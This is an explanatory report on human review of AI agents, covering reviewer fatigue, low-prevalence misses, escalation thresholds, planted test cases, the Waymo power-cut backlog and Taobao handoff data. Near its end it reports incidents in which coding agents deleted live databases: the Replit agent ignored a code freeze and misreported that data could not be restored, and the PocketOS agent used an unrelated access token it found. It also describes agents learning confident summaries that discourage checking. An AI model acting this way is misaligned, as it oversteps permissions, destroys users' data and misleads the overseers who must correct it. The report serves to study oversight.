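Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates misses caused by low sensitivity from misses caused by a high cutoff. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and that the reviewer refuses any case above the cutoff. Dangerous cases look more suspicious on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

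Suppose harmless requests have an average suspicion score of 0, dangerous ones have an average of 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Demands stronger evidence | 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Sees less | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |

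The reviewer in the middle row can tell safe from dangerous as well as before but answers "no problem here" more readily, so misses rise and false alarms fall. The reviewer in the bottom row has become worse at telling safe from dangerous, so both misses and false alarms rise.

When problems are rare, the main change is in people's cutoff, meaning how much evidence they need before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The cutoff shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between participants. Sensitivity, the ability to tell problems from non-problems, changed by 0.13, which could be chance. The true shift in cutoff may be smaller than 1.8, because shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The analysis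 also leaves out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria, because their publications didn't report enough data.

A shift in cutoff alone explains the mammography results less well. The radiologists raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If only the cutoff had changed, the clinic figure should have been about 10%. The radiologists may also have become worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, although with 50 healthy cases, the difference between 10% and 20% is about five mammograms.

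A higher cutoff can be sensible, because when dangerous requests are rare, a slightly suspicious one is probably harmless. Suppose 0.5% of the requests sent to the reviewer in the top row are dangerous, and the reviewer only wants to be right as often as possible. The best cutoff is then about 3.6, and the reviewer approves 95% of the dangerous requests. That goal is a mistake because it treats both errors as equally bad. If approving a dangerous request is 199 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best cutoff returns to 1 and the reviewer approves 16% of the dangerous ones.

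Feedback can make the shift worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the cutoff moved further when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because they were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shifted the other way, counting milder examples as targets. A programmer isn't told whether each approval was right, but usually sees that nothing broke, which may have a similar effect.

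Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when the experiment let them. In harder searches, the chance to correct an answer didn't remove the effect of rarity, as Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A short delay before an approved command runs would give a programmer a chance to cancel a hasty approval.

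Boredom may matter even more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after 25% of searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The result is new, comes from one online experiment, and relies on people's own reports of their attention. If it holds up, giving reviewers fewer tedious requests would help a company more than telling them to be more suspicious.

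### Does attention decline during a shift?

The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect signals during a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for rare, irregular jumps of its hand. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), who studied work schedules for American airport screeners, report that misses in Mackworth's experiment rose after 10 to 15 minutes and that short breaks restored performance.

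Under European Union rules quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), airport cabin-baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then take at least ten minutes off. American screeners had a 30-minute limit, but Speed and colleagues could not establish where it came from.

These limits may be stricter than detection requires. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser et al., 2020), screeners did 60 minutes of simulated baggage screening, either with ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes or without breaks. Performance didn't fall in either group, and the breaks reduced distress but not errors. In longer sessions, professional screeners have found fewer threats after the first hour but have also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

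One explanation is that Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody noticed them, whereas a baggage image stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it. A programmer who lets an agent run and watches its output scroll past has a task closer to Mackworth's, so the vigilance decrement is a bigger worry for people who supervise by interrupting than for people who answer prompts.

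### The agent that seldom asks

An agent that asks for approval only twice a week avoids much of this problem. Two requests a week are too few to tire a reviewer, and if half of them deserve a refusal, real problems aren't rare. But between requests, the reviewer may forget what the agent is working on and get too out of practice to judge its proposals.

In a 1983 paper about automation in industry, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation. Designers automate the work an operator used to do and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails. Stepping in requires skill, which comes from doing the work, and an up-to-date picture of the system, which comes from being involved in it. Better automation takes away both and leaves operators only the unusual cases, which are often the hardest.

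*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

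The best-known measurement of lost skill is a 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI help before and after their clinics introduced a tool that highlights suspicious growths. Afterward, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these unaided examinations. This result is closer to what Bainbridge predicted than anything from the search experiments, because the same kind of specialist did the same task without the machine. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors had also been using AI to help with their own examinations, whereas a reviewer checks a decision an agent has already proposed.

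The rest of the argument has less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. None of the studies they cite tracked people's ability to judge an agent's actions over months of approving them, so the feedback loop is a prediction. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is easier than following an agent through a plan while it acts. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

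The type of escalation probably matters too. In a handoff, the refund reviewer still decides cases and so keeps practising, but only on difficult ones. With an approval prompt, the agent has already done the reasoning, and the reviewer can go months without deciding a refund from scratch.

### What a filter gains and loses

A company can raise the prevalence of dangerous requests in the review queue by filtering out safe ones first. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A filter removes 90% of the 995 safe requests, but it also removes one dangerous request, which no reviewer sees. The reviewer now gets about 104 requests, 4 of them dangerous, so prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 4%.

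The reviewer now sees 4 dangerous requests instead of 5, so the filter increases the number caught only if the reviewer's detection rate rises by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to more than 50%.

The tool-search experiment gives a rough idea of whether that is likely. Detection fell from 84% at 10% prevalence to 70% at 1%. If detection changes by 14 points for every tenfold change in prevalence, it would be about 66% at 0.5% and 78% at 4%. The reviewer would then catch 3.3 of the 5 dangerous requests without the filter and 3.1 of the 4 with it. The rise in prevalence alone would almost make up for the dangerous request the filter misses, and the reviewer would have nearly 900 fewer requests to check.

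Two things could make the filter the better choice. Without it, the reviewer might still have approved the dangerous request it misses, since Anthropic's 1,053 testers rarely refused commands that the company's classifier let through. The filter also gives the reviewer more time for each prompt. Answering 1,000 prompts at five seconds each takes 83 minutes, and a reviewer with only 104 prompts could spend 48 seconds on each in the same time.

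Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant doesn't settle whether this works. Its filter raised the share of unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, and the low-prevalence effect is mostly a problem at rates far below 39%.

### Planted test cases

A company can also raise the prevalence of problems by adding known ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the machine shows a message confirming the artificial image if the screener finds it, or revealing it if the screener misses it. A message also appears when the screener raises an alarm on a bag with no artificial image.

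Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for letters. The planted targets made the students better at finding real ones, with almost no change in false alarms. In one experiment, the students looked for two letters, and most of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted.

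In an agent product, planting deletions as tests may not help a reviewer notice a data leak. The tests have to cover every type of danger the company worries about, and they can't cover types nobody has thought of.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes the low-prevalence effect worse, but this doesn't conflict with giving people feedback on planted cases. People learn that problems are rare when they get feedback on every case, whereas feedback on planted cases reminds them that problems exist. Becker and colleagues found that planting cases helped even without feedback, but they still recommend feedback because it ensures that people see the targets they missed.

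Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe had volunteers look for simulated tumours and planted enough extra ones to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. Planting produced more hits than having two people read each image, which took the same total effort, but it also produced more false alarms. The volunteers' ability to tell images with tumours from those without stayed about the same. Each experiment had only 13 or 14 main observers and could have missed a modest benefit, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased it, and they also increased false alarms.

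More false alarms may be acceptable in an agent product than in breast screening, because a wrongly refused command often leads to one more attempt, while a false alarm in screening means further tests for a healthy woman.

Planting fake dangerous requests also works better after filtering. To raise prevalence to 10%, the company would have to add about 106 fakes to the original 1,000 requests, but only 7 to the 104 that remain after the filter. If it collected 7 results every working day, it would have about 140 after a month, enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. The cost formula for approval prompts uses this catch rate, and few companies have another way to measure it.

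A company that plants test cases has to use the results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office told the Transportation Security Administration to collect complete data on its tests of X-ray operators and analyse it nationally. But Mitchell and colleagues warn about managers using such data to rate staff. Reviewers who expect this may refuse anything that looks like a test. Planted cases also don't cover the decisions an agent never escalates, so the company needs to audit a sample of those.

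### Rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, moving people between tasks and sharing long watches among several people. Buser and colleagues' experiment suggests that breaks during an hour of active review will improve reviewers' comfort more than their accuracy. The case for rotation is stronger when someone watches an agent continuously. Rotation doesn't make real problems more common in either job, so a rested reviewer may still miss them.

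Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI to maintain their skills. The endoscopy result makes this reasonable, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough, or whether practice would have prevented the decline.

The refund shop could try this on ten randomly chosen cases a day, hiding the agent's answer and having the reviewer decide from scratch. At $4 each, the reviews would cost $40 a day. Comparing the two answers would also show how often the reviewer and the agent disagree, which the shop can't learn from a reviewer who always sees the agent's answer first.

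## Can asking more often make a system less safe?

The cost formulas for imperfect reviewers treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. But raising the escalation threshold sends reviewers more cases, and they may judge each case less accurately as their workload grows. Past some point, the errors a tired reviewer misses would outnumber the extra errors that reach a person.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

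*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off for a coding agent. The simulation used 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the rest. Actions scoring at or above a cutoff went to the reviewer, and the others ran. Lowering this cutoff sends more actions to the reviewer, just as raising an escalation threshold does.

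The reviewer in the simulation is a formula. They catch every dangerous action until they have reviewed C cases, which is their capacity. After that, each further case costs them 2 percentage points of reliability, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = 100% − 2% × (cases reviewed − C), within the limits of 20% and 100%

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th case, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action gets through if its risk score is too low to reach the reviewer, or if the reviewer approves it.

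| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate (share of all actions) | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the safest escalation rate, and about 47 get through when everything is escalated. Escalating nothing would let all 83 through, so even an exhausted reviewer is much better than none. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed action from the "block" group as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the policy that scored best was to escalate almost everything.

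The safest escalation rate, 64%, overloads the reviewer. They get 80 cases, more than three times their capacity of 25, and judge the last 16 at 20% reliability. This makes sense because two thirds of the actions are dangerous, and a one-in-five chance of catching a dangerous action is better than letting it run.

Extra escalations do damage because they move every later case back one place. With a capacity of 25, one more harmless request at the start of a long session lowers the reliability of each of 40 later reviews by 2 points.

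The same thing could happen in the refund shop. Suppose its three reviewers tire in this way, each with a capacity of 25, and never overturn a correct decision. If the shop sends them the 150 unsure and very unsure cases, 50 each, they catch about 35 of the 40 errors. If the shop pays $120 more to add 30 of the confident cases, 8% of which are wrong, and all the cases arrive in random order, the reviewers catch only 33 or 34 errors.

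The loss disappears if the reviewers do the doubtful cases first, because the extra, confident cases then come after the important ones. They would catch almost 36 errors. Staff with a queue can sort it this way, though a long queue may still make them rush. But a programmer has to answer prompts in the order the agent needs them.

### How much of this is assumed?

Turan says that his result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. He didn't fit the drop of 2 points per case or the 20% minimum to data about people. He also assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

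The labels are one author's judgements. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who applies rules strictly. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas did.

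The escalation rates in the table are also a poor guide for a real product. Most of a real agent's actions are harmless, so a team that aimed for a 64% rate would flood its reviewers with unnecessary requests.

Turan proposes a human study that, to his knowledge, would produce the first measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agent actions. Anthropic's tester experiment, published two months later, provides only two rough points for such a curve and doesn't show where the decline begins or whether a break reverses it. To find out, researchers would have to place dangerous requests at random positions in sessions of different lengths. A company that already plants test cases could start by recording how many cases each reviewer had handled before each test.

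### Earlier work on tired and busy experts

Turan credits the idea of an expert who tires to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They trained a system called FALCON to decide, for each image in a series, whether an AI classifier or a human expert should label it. FALCON bases each decision on the image and on how many images the expert has already labelled. It can therefore send a hard image to the expert while the expert is fresh, and leave an equally hard one to the classifier later.

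Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on images of everyday objects, colon tissue and mouse bone, and on photographs sorted by emotion, in series of 100 or 200 images. They used simulated experts whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up, then fell slowly at first and faster later, and returned to its starting level before the next series. They compared FALCON with four methods that assume an expert's accuracy never changes. Averaged over every possible way of dividing the work between expert and classifier, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best alternative.

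FALCON's advantage depended on how fast the experts tired. On the everyday objects, when the researchers trained each method on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired and by 5.0 points with experts who tired quickly. Dividing the work between the expert and the classifier beat using either alone when the experts tired, but brought no gain over leaving it all to one of them when the experts hardly tired. Zhang and colleagues also find that asking a person about everything is not the most accurate policy, but they too assumed that people's accuracy declines as they tire.

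Zhang and colleagues describe one of their tests as a real-world human study, but no new human experts took part. They used data from a 1997 paper on reading mammograms, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied that decline to a simulated expert labelling colon tissue. FALCON again did best.

The mammography curve falls much more slowly than Turan's, losing 12 points over 100 cases instead of 80 points over 40. If the refund shop's reviewers started at 78% and declined steadily at the mammography rate, adding the 30 confident cases would raise the number of errors caught from about 30 to about 31.5. Whether asking more often makes a system less safe therefore depends on how quickly reviewers decline, which nobody appears to have measured for agents.

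Other research treats reviewers' capacity as a firm limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a system that assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's worth. It estimates how likely each reviewer and the AI are to judge each case correctly, giving more weight to more serious errors. It then searches for the assignment with the best expected result that stays within every reviewer's limit. Whether a case goes to a person therefore depends on what else is in the batch. The limits can change between batches, so the system can adapt when a reviewer is ill.

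Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier divided them up for review. Across six combinations of alert rates and error costs, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the other methods tested. The simulated analysts made more mistakes on some applications than on others, but they didn't tire. The experiment supports choosing cases carefully within a limit, but a company still has to set that limit.

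### When reviewers run out of time

Even if reviewers never tire, more escalations can do harm because reviewers may not have time for them all. The refund shop's three reviewers have a combined 1,440 minutes a day. At an escalation rate of 15% of all requests, they get 150 cases, which take 1,200 minutes. At 20%, they get 200 cases, which would take 1,600 minutes. They can finish only 180, so the backlog grows by 20 cases a day.

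After 20 days, 400 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than two days before anyone opens it. The manager could tell the reviewers to review all 200 cases a day, which would leave 7.2 minutes for each instead of eight. The queue would stop growing, but the reviews might get worse.

A rate of 15% leaves room for 30 more cases a day. If each of the 1,000 requests had an independent 15% chance of needing a person, the reviewers would get more than 180 cases on fewer than one day in 200. But requests are often not independent. Suppose a courier loses a van carrying 60 parcels, and 60 customers ask for refunds within minutes of each other. The agent escalates all of them for the same reason. The reviewers finish about 22 cases an hour, so the last customer waits more than two and a half hours, even if the day's total is normal.

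### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco while Waymo's driverless cars were on the streets. The cars aren't language-model agents, but they also escalate decisions to people. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice.

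The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They coped well at first, The Voice of San Francisco reports, but sent staff more confirmation requests as the evening went on. A backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. The rule is sensible for one car at one dark junction, but it overwhelmed the staff when a large fleet met the same problem.

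*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, almost two per car. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

The delays affected emergency services too. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its hotline answers. SFMTA cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

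Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, calling the disruption an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote assistants on duty at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars ask rarely and at different times. Outsiders can't check, because Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that neither Waymo nor any of the six other companies Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff step in.

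Companies that run many agents may face the same problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect.

### What to do when the queue is full

If one cause produces many escalations, a person may be able to answer them all at once. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to ask, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The refund shop's manager could also decide once to pay everyone whose parcel was on the lost van. But then nobody looks at the individual cases. An instruction for the whole fleet could be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, and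 one of the 60 customers may already have had a refund.

If the cases have different causes, the shop can lower its escalation threshold while reviewers are busy. Suppose the agent is very unsure about 50 cases and unsure about another 150 on a day when reviewers have time for 180. The shop should leave 20 of the 150 to the agent, which will get about four of them wrong, at a cost of $160. When every reviewer is busy, reviewing one case means leaving out another. The cost of a review therefore rises from $4 in wages to the $8 that reviewing another unsure case would have saved, and the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

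A threshold that moves with the workload has a serious weakness, because it falls when something unusual has happened, which may also be when the agent's confidence is least reliable. Customers with identical requests also get different treatment depending on how busy the shop is.

A time limit, like the timeout AWS recommends, shortens the wait but adds no reviewers. If the agent's decision takes effect when time runs out, the 20 cases that miss review are a roughly random selection from the 200, and about five of them will be wrong. Lowering the threshold would have led to one fewer error, because it chooses cases by confidence instead of by how long they have waited. A limit on response times is more useful when it forces a company to hire enough people. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds,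 according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A safe default action makes waiting for a reviewer less harmful but slows the work. The refund agent can hold a payment, and a coding agent can leave a command unrun and work on something else. Driverless cars generally stop when their software is uncertain. That is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but in San Francisco stationary cars blocked public transport and an ambulance. A company should therefore work out what happens if hundreds of its agents fall back on the default at once. Waymo eventually suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park, which also stopped new requests from joining the queue.

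Reserve staff let a company keep its threshold without making people wait, but they cost money even when nothing goes wrong. If the refund shop can call someone in for just the 160 minutes it needs, it pays $80 to prevent about $160 of errors. A fourth full-time reviewer would cost $240 a day, which is more than the errors cost. KQED reports that Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors it can add remote assistants as demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had added. Reserves also have to be available within minutes and know the work well enough to start at once, which is difficult for people who are needed only a few times a year.

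## What happens when the agent asks too late or not at all?

Even with enough reviewers on duty, help can come too late if the agent waits too long to hand over a case. The best evidence on the timing of handoffs comes from Wang and colleagues' analysis of a field experiment that Alibaba ran at Taobao's support desk in August 2024. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the AI agent on standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. They handled their other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 handled all of theirs without the agent.

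Customers could rate a chat from 1 to 5, and 17% did. After 43% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which the researchers counted as repeat contact. On the standardised requests, using the agent shortened chats by about 15% and lowered the average rating by 0.41 points, with no clear change in repeat contact.

### Results by type of handoff

To find out when human help worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats that the agent had handled under supervision into four groups. A worker took over after a technical alert (a request beyond the agent's abilities) in the first group, after an emotional alert (a frustrated customer) in the second, and on their own judgement in the third. No worker took over in the fourth. The researchers then matched each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled without the agent.

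| How a person took over | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alert | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.)

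Technical handoffs took longer but preserved quality. The estimate makes a rating drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. After an emotional alert, however, customers were less satisfied and more likely to come back with the same problem, and chats took 50% longer.

Chats that supervisors took over on their own judgement went better than those with an emotional alert. The 9-point gap in repeat contact is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point gap in ratings could be, because the two comparisons include only 418 and 446 rated chats.

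Chats that no person took over account for about two thirds of the lost satisfaction, and chats with an emotional alert for less than a fifth. These estimates come from weighting each rating effect by its share of chats, which gives a total loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the main experiment.

Customers in chats that no person took over were no more likely to contact support again than customers who dealt with a person. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. That is plausible, but customers who give up don't contact support again either, so the repeat-contact figure can't show that the agent solved their problems.

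### Why workers did less after an emotional alert

Emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already upset. Judging by the paper's averages, these customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a worker took over, compared with three or four in the other two groups.

After an emotional alert, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 9.9 in the other handoffs. A language model scored their messages lower for seeking information and for the strength of the solutions offered. It rated 44% of them as proactive, compared with about 57% in the other handoffs, but scored them about the same for empathy.

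Wang and colleagues explain this through learned helplessness, psychology's term for giving up after learning that effort makes no difference. In their account, workers see an angry customer late in a failed chat as a lost cause and put in less effort, which makes a good outcome even less likely.

The workers' effort fell modestly, by about one message in ten. Their share of all rounds fell much further, from at least 60% to 43%, but mostly because the agent had already taken up more of the chat.

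The researchers inferred the workers' motives from their messages, and other explanations fit too. Workers may have had fewer questions to ask customers who had already described the problem to the agent. Some customers were probably angry about a decision that the worker had no power to change. Pay may also have mattered. The paper says workers could earn a quality bonus for chats outside the agent's category but were paid only by volume for chats inside it, so they gained little by spending another ten minutes on an angry customer.

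### Did the late handoff cause the damage?

Random assignment supports the overall finding that using the agent lowered ratings on standardised requests. It doesn't support the comparison between types of handoff, because Alibaba randomised workers, while the type of handoff depended on what happened during each chat.

The matching used only what was known at the start, such as the kind of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance. But the algorithm picked out the emotional chats because customers later became upset. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry whoever answers, because the shop won't give them a refund, and that angry customers rate their chats 2.5 on average while everyone else averages 3.7. The emotional group would contain only angry customers, but just one in ten of their matches would be angry, so the matches would average 3.58. The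 emotional group would score about 1.1 points lower even if the late handoff did no harm.

That case is invented, but it shows that selection alone could produce a gap as large as the study's 0.93 points. The true effect of late handoffs is probably smaller than the table suggests.

The same problem affects the chats that nobody took over, but in the opposite direction. Nothing prompted the algorithm or the supervisors to step in, so these chats were probably easier than their matches. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, and the real harm may have been greater.

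Supervisors chose which chats to take over, and Alibaba didn't record whether the reason was technical or emotional. Their handoffs came about as early as the technical ones but still had lower ratings than their matches, so stepping in early was not enough by itself to keep customers satisfied. (Supervisors may also have picked the more difficult chats.)

Alibaba could test the effect of timing directly by randomising when the algorithm alerts a worker. In half the chats, it would send the alert at the first sign of frustration, and in the other half it would wait as it does now. Any difference in ratings would then come from the timing.

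The agent dates from May 2024. Current models can probably solve many of the requests it couldn't, so the 44.1% share of technical handoffs is weak evidence about a new product. The experiment doesn't show whether customers now react differently to an agent that fails.

### Replit, July 2025

A late handoff on a support desk mostly wastes time and loses goodwill, but a coding agent that doesn't ask can destroy data before anyone has a chance to respond.

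In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing may change on the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.

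Lemkin had explicitly told the agent to escalate. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes his instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only messages to the model, and Replit's software didn't enforce them. The agent could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production (the system real customers use), as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains.

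Replit also had no trigger for escalating unexpected results. Just before the deletion, the agent's database queries came back empty. When a database that should contain data returns none, the agent has probably misunderstood something and should stop and ask. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but models produce such explanations after the event, and they may not describe the real cause.

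The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described how to undo database changes. So a user who has just lost data shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the damage.

Afterwards, Replit began separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. With separate databases, an agent that fails to ask during development can damage only test data.

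### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms.

The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command in nine seconds.

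The agent should have asked when the credential failed, and again when it needed a token that nobody had given it for the task. A month earlier, Anthropic described a similar case from its own incident log, where an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens without asking. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block such searches, but PocketOS was using Cursor.

The agent should also have asked before deleting anything. Its instructions banned destructive or irreversible commands unless the user requested them, but the wording referred to git, the software programmers use to track versions of code. This command went to a hosting provider, so a literal reading of the rule wouldn't cover it, although the rule's purpose clearly does. A confidence threshold might not have helped either. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the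 test system, and if that is true, it may have been wrong but confident enough to pass the threshold.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that someone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, and deletions made that way took effect immediately.

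Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab disputes this, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the narrower options obvious.

PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday without their recent bookings. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that users could now also undo deletions made through the API within 48 hours.

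An approval prompt showing the raw command might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a programmer who thought the agent was repairing a test system could easily have approved it. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a person typing the volume's name.

There is no reliable figure for how often agents ask too late or not at all. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, found 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. A Russian summary, RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, adds that Cyera examined 344 incidents at companies, 65 of which involved damage from deleted data. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. But Cyera sells products for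 controlling agents, and its estimate assumes that people would refuse the dangerous requests, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the ones they were shown.

### Which triggers act early enough?

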